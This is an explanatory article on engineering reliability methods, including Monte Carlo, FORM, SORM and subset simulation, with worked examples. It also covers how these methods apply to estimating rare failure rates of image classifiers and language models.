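# Engineering reliability methods for rare failures and their use in machine learning safety estimation

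## Failure probability and the cost of measuring it by plain sampling

Structural reliability is the branch of engineering that estimates how likely a bridge, a building or a dam is to fail. The probability is often one in a hundred thousand a year or less, and engineers can't build enough copies of a structure to measure it directly. They instead calculate it from a model of the loads and materials, and over several decades they have developed methods that estimate very small probabilities with a manageable number of model runs. Developers of machine learning systems now face a similar problem. An image classifier, a controller that steers a car or a language model may fail too rarely for an ordinary test to find any failures, but run so often that failures still happen every day. Some researchers have therefore borrowed the engineers' methods.

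### The limit-state function

A reliability calculation starts with a list of the uncertain quantities that matter, such as wind speed, the weight of the floors and the strength of the steel. Call the whole list x. The engineer assigns it a probability density f(x), the input distribution, which describes how likely each combination of values is. The second ingredient is a limit-state function g(x), a number that is positive when the structure is safe and zero or negative when it fails. The failure probability is the total probability of the failing combinations:

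p = P[g(x) ≤ 0] = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over every x for which g(x) ≤ 0.

The simplest case has two inputs, the strength R of a beam and the load S on it, measured in the same units, with g = R − S. Suppose the strength is normal with mean 200 and standard deviation 20, and the load is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 15, independently of the strength. Because g is the difference of two independent normal variables, it is also normal, with mean 200 − 100 = 100 and standard deviation √(20² + 15²) = 25. The beam fails if g is zero or less, which is at least 100/25 = 4 standard deviations below the mean. The probability of failure is therefore Φ(−4), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 32,000.

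The 4 in this example is the reliability index, β. Engineers usually quote β rather than the probability, and convert between the two with p = Φ(−β). Once the inputs have been rescaled to standard normal variables, β is the distance from the origin to the design point, which is the most likely failure. The beam is on average twice as strong as it needs to be, but that ratio alone is a poor measure of its safety. If the standard deviation of the strength rises from 20 to 30 and both means stay the same, β drops to 2.98 and the failure probability rises about 45-fold, to 1.4 × 10⁻³.

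Real structures rarely allow a calculation this short. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) describes the usual case, in which g has no formula. For each x, a computer must calculate the response of the whole structure, usually by the finite element method, which divides the structure into many small pieces and solves for them together. The list x can easily hold a thousand numbers, because an earthquake or a storm enters the model as a long series of forces over time. Covering that many inputs with a grid is impossible in practice, since even two values per input would require 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs, or about 10³⁰¹.

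### The reliability that building codes require

In Europe, how small p should be depends on the consequences of failure. BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), the British edition of the first-generation Eurocode on the basis of structural design, recommends minimum values of β for three reliability classes. The table adds the corresponding probabilities.

| Class | Typical buildings | β over 1 year | β over 50 years |
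|---|---|---|---|
| RC1 | farm storage, greenhouses | 4.2 (p ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵) | 3.3 (p ≈ 4.8 × 10⁻⁴) |
| RC2 | homes, offices | 4.7 (p ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁶) | 3.8 (p ≈ 7.2 × 10⁻⁵) |
| RC3 | grandstands, concert halls | 5.2 (p ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁷) | 4.3 (p ≈ 8.5 × 10⁻⁶) |

The reference period matters as much as the index. The beam with β = 4 is good enough for an office if the load in the example is the largest in 50 years, but it falls well short of what an office requires if that load is the largest in a single year.

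A second generation of Eurocodes is replacing the first, although the older documents remain the default standard in the UK until 30 March 2028, according to BSI's *Eurocode basis of structural and geotechnical design*. The central target has not changed. *EN 1990 'Eurocode'* (Formichi, 2025) gives it as a reliability index of β = 3.8 over 50 years, with the final choice left to national authorities. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) instead sets one-year targets in *Target Reliability*, ranging from 3.1 to 4.7. They are lower where extra safety is expensive and higher where failure would be grave, and the target for the most common design situation is 4.2 (about 10⁻⁵ a year). For ordinary buildings in the United States, STRUCTURE magazine (2022) reports an index of 3.0 and an annual failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵ under the loading standard ASCE 7-22. The index appears to cover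 50 years and the probability one, since Φ(−3.0) is 1.3 × 10⁻³, which divided by 50 gives about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

Dividing by 50 is an approximation. de Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars (2023), in *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts*, point out that the one-year and fifty-year columns of the Eurocode table agree only if failure in one year is independent of failure in the next. Traffic may be roughly independent from year to year, but the bridge's strength and self-weight stay the same. When they modelled a concrete bridge with no deterioration and no growth in traffic, the yearly chance of failure was highest at the start and then fell. A bridge that happens to be weak tends to fail early, so each year of survival is some evidence that the bridge is not weak. The same issue arises with prompts, as discussed below.

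These probabilities also do not predict how many buildings will fall down. EN 1990 describes them as "notional" and uses them to compare designs and calibrate its safety factors. They leave out gross human error, on which actual failure rates depend heavily. Even within the model, reliability varies widely between designs. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) calculated the reliability of 810 representative design cases and found an average 50-year β of 3.74, 3.51 or 3.48, depending on which of three permitted equations the designer uses to combine loads. Under the first equation, individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, a difference of a factor of about 2,400 in failure probability. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) also found a large scatter, but with averages that generally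 exceed the target. Both studies had to choose probability models for the loads and materials, and Köhler and colleagues warn that their absolute values depend on those choices.

### Estimating the probability by counting

The obvious way to estimate p is plain Monte Carlo, which draws N independent cases from the input distribution, runs the model on each and divides the number of failures by N. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, so its accuracy depends only on how much it varies between samples of N cases.

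Score each case 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The score has mean p. Its square is the same as itself, so the mean of the square is also p, and the variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). Averaging N independent scores divides the variance by N, which gives the estimate a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by the true value p gives the coefficient of variation:

δ = √((1 − p)/(Np)).

For small p, δ is close to 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of failures. An error of 10% (δ = 0.1) therefore takes about 100 observed failures, however rare the failures are. That means 10⁶ runs for p = 10⁻⁴, the example Zuev gives, and 10⁸ runs for p = 10⁻⁶. If one run takes a minute, 10⁸ runs take a single computer 190 years. Cutting the error from 10% to 1% requires 100 times as many runs.

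The formula does not depend on the number of inputs, so plain Monte Carlo works as well with a thousand uncertain quantities as with two. It also needs no assumption about the shape of the failure region, so engineers often use it to check more sophisticated methods on problems where they can run enough samples.

A test often ends with no failures. The estimate is then zero, and the tester can't use the formula for δ because it requires the unknown p. The tester can still bound p by asking which values would make a result with no failures surprising. If the failure probability is p, the chance of N independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/N. This result is called the rule of three, and it means that after N trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound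 on the failure probability is about 3/N. A thousand trials without a failure give a bound of 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million requires three million such trials.

Three million trials is far fewer than 10⁸ because showing that p lies below a limit is easier than measuring it. But a system is likely to pass only if its true failure probability is well below the limit. A system with a failure probability of exactly 10⁻⁶ completes three million trials without a failure only 5% of the time, rising to about 74% if the probability is 10⁻⁷. A single failure raises the bound from 3/N to roughly 4.7/N, and a tester who ignores that failure and restarts the count no longer has a 95% bound.

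### The same quantities in machine learning

The translation is easiest for machines that move. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews tests of systems in which software controls something physical, such as self-driving cars and aircraft collision avoidance. The random inputs are disturbances in the environment over time, such as a pedestrian's movements, and the failure probability is the chance that a disturbance drawn from the model causes the system to violate its safety requirement. There is often a natural measure of closeness to failure, which for collisions can be the smallest distance between the two vehicles. One of the survey's examples forbids two aircraft from being within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A suitable g takes the larger of "horizontal separation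 minus 500" and "vertical separation minus 100" at each moment, and then the smallest such value over the flight. This g is positive if at least one of the two separations exceeds its limit at every moment.

For an image classifier, g is the margin. The network gives every possible label a score and answers with the highest, so let

g(x) = (score of the correct label) − (highest score among the other labels).

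If a picture of a cat scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and less for everything else, then g = 0.5 and the classifier is narrowly right. A negative g means a mistake, and a tie (g = 0) also counts as one. Here too, the failure probability depends on the input distribution. A classifier that gets 5% of fresh photographs from the test set's source wrong can have a failure probability of one in a million on randomly generated noisy copies of a single photograph.

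Language models complicate this because chance can enter in two places. Users send different prompts, and the model usually draws its answer at random, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A judge, which may be another model or a rule written by a person, then labels each answer as a failure or not. This leaves three different probabilities.

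- With random prompts and a fixed response rule, such as always taking the most probable next token, each prompt either fails or does not. The failure probability is the share of prompts that fail, weighted by how often they occur.
- With one fixed prompt x and randomly sampled answers, the failure probability is q(x), the chance that an answer to that prompt fails.
- With both random, as in ordinary use, the failure probability is the average of q(x) over the distribution of prompts.

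Two imaginary models that answer only yes or no show how much the failure probability can depend on whether the prompt, the answer or both are random. Model A always answers one prompt in a million wrongly and the rest correctly. Model B has a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong answer on every prompt. If both the prompt and the answer are random, each model fails with probability 10⁻⁶. If each model instead always gives its more probable answer, model A still fails on one prompt in a million, but model B never fails, because its wrong answer is never the more probable one. If the prompt is fixed and the answer is sampled, model B fails with probability 10⁻⁶ on any prompt, while model A fails with probability 0 or 1, depending on the prompt. Retrying the same prompt therefore almost always corrects an error from model B but never corrects one from model A.

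The difference also changes what a test is worth. Suppose a tester draws n prompts and samples m answers to each. The variance of the estimated overall failure probability is

Var(q)/n + E[q(1 − q)]/(nm),

where Var and E are the variance and the average over prompts. More answers per prompt shrink only the second term. Ten prompts with 100,000 answers each make a million answers. For model B they are as good as a million independent trials. For model A they are worth ten, and ten trials without a failure put the upper bound on the failure probability at about 26%. This is the bridge problem again: repeated answers to one prompt share that prompt, just as successive years share one bridge. A tester who does not yet know whether a model is more like A or like B can apply the rule of three safely only to the number of separately drawn prompts.

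### Small probabilities at scale

A failure probability of 10⁻⁶ is usually per structure per year in structural engineering and per query in software. A service that answers a billion queries a day with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per query, taken over both prompts and answers, produces 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000 failures a day on average, or 365,000 a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on the kind of failure, since clumsy sentences would hardly matter at that rate but working instructions for a weapon would matter a great deal.

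Ordinary testing gives very little information about failure rates this low. Even after ten thousand prompts without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴. At a billion queries a day, that still allows 300,000 failures daily. Showing with 95% confidence that the service averages no more than one failure a day would take three billion trials without a failure. That is as many queries as the service handles in three days, and a judge would have to check every answer.

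Three families of methods aim to use far fewer runs. First- and second-order methods search for the design point and estimate the failure probability from its distance and the shape of the nearby boundary between safe and failing cases. Splitting methods, of which subset simulation is the best known in engineering, use a series of intermediate levels, each fairly likely to be reached from the one before, and multiply the conditional probabilities of reaching them. Importance sampling draws cases from an altered distribution in which failures are common and weights each case to correct for the change.

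## First- and second-order methods, which work from the nearest failure point

For the beam with β = 4, plain Monte Carlo needs about three million runs to get within 10% of the failure probability. The first-order reliability method (FORM) needs only a handful of runs, because it uses only the distance to the design point. The second-order reliability method (SORM) also corrects for the curvature of the boundary at that point. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) describes the two methods as perhaps still the most important results behind modern design codes.

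### Putting the inputs on one scale

Distances mean little when the inputs have different units, such as metres per second and tonnes. The engineer therefore replaces the inputs x₁, …, xₙ with independent standard normal variables u₁, …, uₙ. If the inputs are already independent and normal, the engineer only has to subtract each input's mean and divide by its standard deviation, as *Adaptive Importance Sampling based Neural Network framework for Reliability and Sensitivity Prediction* (2020) does for composite laminates. The beam's strength becomes R = 200 + 20u₁ and its load becomes S = 100 + 15u₂.

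If an independent input is not standard normal, the transformation u = Φ⁻¹(F(x)) converts it to a standard normal variable by matching percentiles, where F(x) is the probability of a value no greater than x. For example, a wind speed at its 99th percentile becomes u = 2.33, the 99th percentile of a standard normal variable.

Dependent inputs take more work. The Rosenblatt transformation handles them one at a time:

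u₁ = Φ⁻¹(F₁(x₁)), u₂ = Φ⁻¹(F₂(x₂ | x₁)), u₃ = Φ⁻¹(F₃(x₃ | x₁, x₂)), and so on.

Here F₂(x₂ | x₁) is the distribution of the second input given the first, such as wave height given wind speed. The transformation is exact, but engineers seldom know all the conditional distributions it requires. Reordering the inputs does not change the true failure probability, but it can change FORM's estimate because it changes the shape of the boundary in u-space.

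The Nataf transformation needs only the distribution of each input and the correlations between inputs. It first matches percentiles to get zᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(xᵢ)). It then assumes that the z's are jointly normal, with a correlation matrix C chosen to reproduce the correlations among the original inputs. Finally, it removes the correlation by setting u = L⁻¹z, where L is the lower-triangular matrix for which LLᵀ = C. Joint normality is a strong assumption in the tails, because two loads modeled this way rarely reach their extremes together unless they are almost perfectly correlated. If storms bring extreme wind and extreme waves at once, a Nataf model can underestimate the failure probability, and this error is separate from any introduced by FORM's own approximation.

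### Searching for the design point

In standard normal space the probability density at u is proportional to exp(−|u|²/2), so it depends only on the distance |u| from the origin. The most likely failure point is therefore the one nearest the origin, which can be found by minimising |u| subject to g(u) ≤ 0.

Hasofer and Lind (1974) proposed this distance as the reliability index. Engineers had previously approximated g by a linear function at the mean of the inputs and divided the approximation's mean by its standard deviation. That older index depends on how the engineer writes g. The beam fails when R − S ≤ 0, or equivalently when R/S − 1 ≤ 0. The older calculation gives an index of 4 for the first formula and 2.77 for the second, and the corresponding probabilities differ by a factor of nearly 90. The distance to the nearest failure is 4 for both formulas because they describe the same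 failures.

The standard search is the Hasofer–Lind–Rackwitz–Fiessler iteration, which also carries the names of the two engineers who extended the method to inputs that are not normal. From the current point uₖ, the next point is

uₖ₊₁ = [∇g(uₖ)·uₖ − g(uₖ)] ∇g(uₖ) / |∇g(uₖ)|²,

where ∇g is the gradient, the list of slopes of g with respect to each input. The formula replaces g with its linear approximation at uₖ, finds the plane on which that approximation is zero, and jumps to the point of the plane closest to the origin. The table shows the iteration for the awkward version of the beam problem, g = R/S − 1, starting from the means.

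| Update | Strength R | Load S | Distance from origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 169.2 | 134.6 | 2.77 |
| 2 | 142.3 | 140.8 | 3.96 |
| 3 | 136.2 | 136.3 | 4.002 |
| 4 | 136.0 | 136.0 | 4.000 |

If this beam fails, the most likely combination is a strength of 136 and a load of 136. In standard normal space, the design point is (−3.2, 2.4).

The amount of computation depends mainly on how the gradient is obtained, and is about the same for rarer failures. If the engineer has to estimate the gradient by nudging each input in turn, a model with 1,000 inputs takes 1,001 runs per update. Some models, including neural networks, can compute the whole gradient at once with about as much computation as a few runs. Chiron (2023), in *Estimation de probabilité de défaillance et de sa sensibilité locale*, a doctoral thesis on failure probabilities in high dimension, says FORM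 takes fewer than a hundred evaluations of g in total when the gradient is available.

On a strongly curved boundary, the iteration may overshoot and cycle between two points, so practical versions shorten the step when g and the distance stop improving. It may also settle on a point that is closer to the origin than its neighbours but farther away than another failure elsewhere. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* notes that the method assumes g falls as the search moves towards the nearest failure. If g is flat, or rises before it falls, its gradient does not lead the search to that failure.

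### From a distance to a probability

FORM replaces the true boundary with the plane that touches it at the design point. The standard normal distribution is the same in every direction, so the axes can be rotated until the design point lies on the first axis at distance β. The far side of the plane is then the region u₁ ≥ β, which has probability Φ(−β). For the beam this gives Φ(−4) = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is exact because the boundary R = S is a straight line.

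The direction of the design point also indicates how much each variable contributes to the uncertainty in g. For the beam, where g = R − S, the gradient points along (0.8, −0.6). Squaring these components shows that 0.64 of the variance of g comes from the strength and 0.36 from the load. A builder who wants a safer beam without changing either mean should start by reducing the variability of the steel.

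Unlike plain Monte Carlo, FORM gives a single estimate with no error bar. The error depends on the shape of the boundary away from the design point, a region the method does not examine. Chiron calls this the major weakness of both FORM and SORM.

### Correcting for curvature

SORM fits a curved surface to the boundary instead of a plane. With the design point again at distance β along the first axis, and v₁, …, vₙ₋₁ as the remaining coordinates, the boundary near the design point is approximately

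u₁ = β + ½(κ₁v₁² + … + κₙ₋₁vₙ₋₁²).

The κ's are the principal curvatures. A positive κ means the boundary bends away from the origin, which shrinks the failure region, and a negative κ means it bends back around the origin.

Breitung (1984) derived a simple formula for the probability beyond such a surface. Fix the v's for a moment and call the extra distance t = ½Σκᵢvᵢ². The chance that u₁ exceeds β + t is Φ(−β − t), and when β is large and t is small, this is close to Φ(−β)e^(−βt). Each v is a standard normal variable, and the average of exp(−βκᵢvᵢ²/2) over vᵢ is (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2). Multiplying the averages together gives

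p ≈ Φ(−β) ∏ (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2).

With two inputs there is only one curvature. If β = 4 and κ = 0.1, the correction factor is 1.4^(−1/2) = 0.85, so FORM's estimate is 18% too high. Few engineers would worry about an error of that size. The formula becomes exact as β grows while the number of inputs stays fixed.

Computing the curvatures requires the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of g, which has about 500,000 distinct entries for 1,000 inputs. When an accurate Hessian is unavailable, Chiron recommends point-fitting SORM, which locates several points on the boundary around the design point and fits the surface through them.

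Researchers in other fields have arrived at the same mathematics. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) studies power grids with the theory of large deviations, which describes how the probabilities of extreme events shrink. When the uncertainty is normally distributed, the theory's "instanton", the most likely way for the collapse to happen, is the design point, and the rate I, which governs how fast the probability falls, is β²/2. The theory's second-order formula has the same product of curvature terms as SORM. The paper also handles some non-normal inputs without a Rosenblatt or Nataf transformation, by describing them as a mixture of normal distributions and adding up the failure probabilities of the mixture's components.

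### Several design points

FORM and SORM each approximate the failure boundary around one point. Suppose a structure fails if u₁ ≥ 4 or u₁ ≤ −4. It has two design points, one on each side of the origin, and a search that stops at the first gives half the true probability. A factor of two is a mild error, but the error grows with the number of separate ways to fail, and it always makes the estimated failure probability too low.

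Chiron describes a remedy by Der Kiureghian and Dakessian (1998). After each search, they add a bulge to g around the design point, so that its surroundings count as safe, and start the next search on the opposite side of the origin. They stop when the search returns a spurious point at the edge of an earlier bulge. The engineer must then combine the results without counting any overlap twice. When the system fails if any one of K components fails, FORM replaces each component's failure boundary with a tangent plane and uses a K-dimensional normal distribution to calculate the probability of falling beyond at least one plane. Adding up the K separate values of Φ(−βₖ) is simpler and gives an upper limit on this probability. Neither calculation includes a failure region that every search missed.

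An image classifier with ten labels has this structure, because it can mislabel each picture in nine ways. If all nine boundaries were flat and 4 units away, the failure probability could be as high as 9Φ(−4) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁴.

### Why the design point can mislead in high dimension

The squared length of a standard normal vector with n components is the sum of n squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2. The sum has mean n and standard deviation √(2n), so the length is close to √n, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large n is. With 1,000 inputs, nearly all the probability lies in a shell between about 30 and 34 units from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, but so little volume lies near it that a sample almost never lands there.

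A design point at distance 4 is much closer to the origin than this shell. Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, pointed out that this is typical. As Chiron explains their argument, the design point is the most likely single failure, but its neighbourhood contains almost none of the failure probability. A failing sample typically has a first coordinate just above 4 and ordinary values for the other thousand, which puts it about 32 units from the design point.

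If the boundary is flat, Φ(−β) is exact for any number of inputs, because failing samples far from the design point still lie beyond the same plane. Distance causes error only when the boundary is also curved. Suppose β = 4 and the boundary has a curvature of 0.01 in each of 1,000 directions. That is the curvature of a circle with a radius of 100 units, so the boundary looks flat near the design point. But a typical sample has Σvᵢ² ≈ 1,000, and there the boundary is ½ × 0.01 × 1,000 = 5 units farther out, at 9 instead of 4. Breitung's correction factor is 1.04^(−500), or about 3 × 10⁻⁹.

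That factor is unreliable because its derivation assumed that t was small, and here t is about 5, larger than β. For a boundary with exactly this parabolic shape, we can calculate the true probability for comparison.

| Curvature in each of 1,000 directions | FORM | Breitung's formula | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 (bends away from the origin) | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
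| 0 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| −0.01 (bends around the origin) | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 23,000 | 0.84 |

In the top row, Breitung's formula moves the estimate in the right direction, but the result is still more than 100,000 times too high. The bottom row is more worrying. Although the system fails 84% of the time, FORM gives a failure probability of 1 in 32,000 and Breitung's formula gives 23,000. Breitung's figure is obviously wrong because a probability can't exceed 1, but FORM's looks reasonable.

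*A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* (2004) concluded that procedures that perform well with few inputs may become impractical with many, but that some types of Monte Carlo simulation remain usable. In *The role of the design point for calculating failure probabilities*, Valdebenito, Pradlwarter and Schuëller (2010) gave an example of a problem with many inputs in which approximations built around the design point are inaccurate. Chiron cites their work for the warning that FORM can be heavily biased unless g is linear, especially with many inputs.

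FORM can still be accurate when n is large. Robjanghvad and Youwai (2026), in *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator for the reliability*, studied a three-metre-high soil slope whose spatially varying strength was described by 200 standard normal variables. The shell is then about 14 units from the origin, while a failure probability of 10⁻³ corresponds to a design point at 3.1. They ran FORM on fast approximations of the slope model, and it agreed with plain Monte Carlo and importance sampling down to about 10⁻³. A likely reason is that the boundary was nearly flat, since a linear formula for the logarithm of the slope's factor of safety predicted the failure probability as well as their neural network did. The choice of slope model behind g affected the results more, with a simpler standard analysis of the same slopes giving failure probabilities 2.6 and 8.3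 times lower in the two cases compared.

FORM can therefore work with hundreds of inputs, but an engineer can't tell from the design point alone whether a problem is like the slope or like the bottom row of the table. One check is to compare FORM's estimates with sampling results at larger failure probabilities, where failures are common enough to count. Agreement there gives some reassurance about smaller probabilities, provided the shape of the boundary doesn't change as the probability falls.

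### Image classifiers under random noise

Suppose a tester takes one correctly classified picture x₀ and adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The classifier is deterministic, so only the input is random. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) calls the chance of a wrong label the "probabilistic vulnerability" and defines it using the same margin as g, with the sign reversed. The noisy picture is x₀ + σu, where u is already in standard normal space, so no Rosenblatt or Nataf step is needed. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) allows noise that is correlated between pixels, which requires only one more linear change of variables.

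The design point is then the smallest change to the picture that makes the classifier wrong. Machine learning researchers call this a minimal adversarial perturbation and have built algorithms, known as attacks, that search for it. If r is the length of this perturbation (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes), then β = r/σ and FORM's estimate is Φ(−r/σ). Thales' software package *Statistical Reliability ML* estimates a network's failure probability under noise by plain Monte Carlo, FORM or importance sampling. For FORM and importance sampling, it can use an existing library of attacks to find the design point.

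A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, here with values between 0 and 1. If the smallest adversarial perturbation has length 0.5 and the noise has σ = 0.1, then β = 5 and FORM gives a failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5, eleven times that of the perturbation, but it almost never causes an error if the boundary is flat. This is because the noise is spread over 3,072 directions, and its component in the direction of the perturbation is usually about 0.1.

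Ford, Gilmer, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used this relationship in reverse in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. If a classifier with a flat boundary gets a fraction p of noisy copies wrong, the nearest error to the clean image is at distance r = −σΦ⁻¹(p). An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 gives a distance of 0.23, which is far smaller than the noise. They argued that errors in noise and small adversarial perturbations are two signs of the same weakness, and that real image classifiers come fairly close to the flat-boundary prediction. They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which doesn't require a flat boundary. It guarantees that for any set of errors with probability p below one half, at least half of the noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of an error. This guarantee doesn't extend to the clean image that FORM starts from, which may be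 farther from an error.

The absence of errors in noise is much weaker evidence. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) found that standard image networks could withstand large random noise but remained vulnerable to small adversarial changes, and argued that this is expected with high-dimensional inputs. The numbers above support this. If a classifier makes no errors on ten thousand noisy copies, p is below 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. For a flat boundary, that means the nearest error is at least 3.4σ away. The noise in a 3,072-input picture has a length of about 55σ, so an adversarial change about one-sixteenth as long could still cause an error.

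In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) used an adversarial attack to find a vulnerable region, then concentrated importance sampling there and reweighted the samples. FORM assumes a flat boundary, but this method doesn't have to because it evaluates the network at many points. They compared it with FORM, SORM and cross-entropy importance sampling, which adjusts its proposal distribution in stages. The tests used MNIST, which contains handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10, which contains colour pictures with 3,072 inputs each. They report accurate estimates for a variety of networks on both datasets.

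They also acknowledge that the method depends on how well the attack works and cannot handle very high-dimensional data such as ImageNet. A typical ImageNet classifier takes 224 × 224 pixel images in three colours, or 150,528 inputs, 49 times as many as CIFAR-10. The shell then has a radius of about 388, and a design point a few units from the origin gives very little guidance about where in the shell the failures are. Tit's doctoral thesis, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation* (2024), likewise reports difficulty applying traditional reliability methods to the high-dimensional data used in deep learning. MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are small by current standards, so success on them is encouraging mainly for small inputs.

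Dependence on the attack is a problem at any size. If the attack misses the nearest failure and finds a farther one, β is too large and FORM's probability is too low. If the nearest failure is at a distance of 4 and the attack finds one at 4.4, the estimate is six times too low. The same 10% error at a distance of 8 makes it about 900 times too low. For small networks, exhaustive optimisation methods can find the true nearest failure and remove this error. But even a perfect search doesn't bound the failure probability. If a proof shows that no failure lies within 5 units of the origin, failures could still fill almost all of a shell 55 units away.

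### Networks without curvature and inputs without distance

Many image classifiers are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network made of ReLUs and linear operations is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into a huge number of regions and every output is a linear function of the input within each region. The second derivatives are therefore zero everywhere except on the boundaries between regions, where they do not exist. A SORM program that computes the Hessian at the design point will normally find no curvature, set every correction factor to 1 and return the FORM answer.

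The boundary still bends, but it does so at the creases. An artificial network with 1,001 independent standard normal inputs shows how much that can matter. Let

g(u) = 4 − u₁ − 0.05 × Σ max(0, uᵢ − 1),

where the sum runs over the other 1,000 inputs. The design point is (4, 0, …, 0). Every term of the sum is zero there and the boundary is perfectly flat, so FORM and Hessian-based SORM agree on 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. In a typical sample, however, about 160 of the 1,000 terms are active, and together they lower g by about 4.2. The true failure probability is 56%. Agreement between FORM and SORM, which an engineer might take as a sign that curvature is negligible, means nothing for such a network.

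Point-fitting SORM can capture some of this bending because it uses points on the boundary some distance from the design point. It typically needs two such points per direction, or more than 6,000 for a CIFAR-10 image, and the result depends on how far out the tester places them. Networks with smooth activation functions do have useful second derivatives, but Breitung's formula still has errors in high dimensions.

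Text raises a more basic difficulty, because a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and has no natural position in standard normal space. The inverse Rosenblatt transformation can impose an artificial one. The vocabulary is put in some order, and each token gets an interval of the normal axis whose probability equals the token's own, so a standard normal draw selects tokens at the right rates. Repeating this with each token's probability given the earlier tokens generates whole prompts.

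Distances in such a space depend on the order of the token list, which is arbitrary. Suppose a system fails on exactly one token, which has probability 10⁻⁶. If that token comes last in the list, its interval starts at u = 4.75, and FORM correctly gives Φ(−4.75) ≈ 10⁻⁶. If the tester moves it to the middle of the list, its interval is at the origin, so β is zero and FORM gives 50%, even though the system hasn't changed. The gradient doesn't help either, because g is constant across each interval and jumps at its edge.

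Language models turn tokens into lists of numbers called embeddings. A tester could add normally distributed noise to the embeddings and use gradients to search for a design point, but this would estimate the failure probability under that noise. That probability has no known relation to the failure probability over real prompts, because most points between embeddings correspond to no prompt that anyone could type.

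## Subset simulation, which turns one rare event into several common ones

FORM and SORM approximate the whole failure region from one point, so their estimates can be badly wrong when the boundary curves in many directions. Subset simulation uses sampling instead and needs no gradient. Au and Beck introduced it in *Estimation of small failure probabilities in high dimensions by subset simulation* (2001), with the safety of buildings and bridges during earthquakes in mind.

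The idea resembles working out the chance of twenty heads in a row. That chance is about one in a million, but nobody needs a million attempts to find it, because each toss succeeds half the time and 0.5²⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁶. For a structure, the engineer picks a falling series of thresholds c₁ > c₂ > … > c_L = 0 and lets Fⱼ be the event that g ≤ cⱼ. Every case in F₂ is also in F₁, every case in F₃ is also in F₂, and the last event is failure. The failure probability is therefore

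p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_L | F_{L−1}).

If each of six factors is 0.1, then p is 10⁻⁶. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate a probability of 0.1 fairly well.

Physicists had used a similar idea half a century earlier. Kahn and Harris (1951) studied particles passing through a shield that stops nearly all of them. Suppose the shield has six layers and each stops nine particles in ten. Out of 10,000 simulated particles, an average of 0.01 would get through. If the program replaces every particle that crosses a layer with ten copies, each with a tenth of its weight, about 10,000 particles reach every layer and the weights keep the final count correct. *Bayesian subset simulation* (Bect, Li and Vazquez, 2016) describes this technique, called multilevel splitting, as the origin of subset simulation.

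Copies of a particle soon separate because each continues on its own random path. A bridge with a given strength and load has no such path, so two copies of the same x would stay identical. Au and Beck used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to make the copies differ.

### The algorithm

1. Draw N independent cases from the input distribution and calculate g for each.
2. Sort the cases by g and set the first threshold so that a fixed fraction p₀, usually 10%, falls at or below it.
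3. Use the cases that pass as seeds. From each seed, run a Markov chain of 1/p₀ samples (counting the seed) that never leaves the region below the threshold. This gives N samples again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new samples until at least a fraction p₀ of them have g ≤ 0.

If there are L sets and the last contains N_F failures, the estimate is p₀^(L−1) × N_F/N. MCMC programs usually discard the early part of a chain because it still depends on an arbitrary starting point. Subset simulation can keep it because the seeds already follow the input distribution restricted to the region.

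The first set takes N evaluations of g, and each later set takes N(1 − p₀), because the seeds already have values of g. With N = 1,000, p₀ = 0.1 and a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the method needs six sets and 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 evaluations. A failure ten times rarer needs only 900 more. Zuev used 9,100 samples to estimate a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ in a two-input problem and got 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰.

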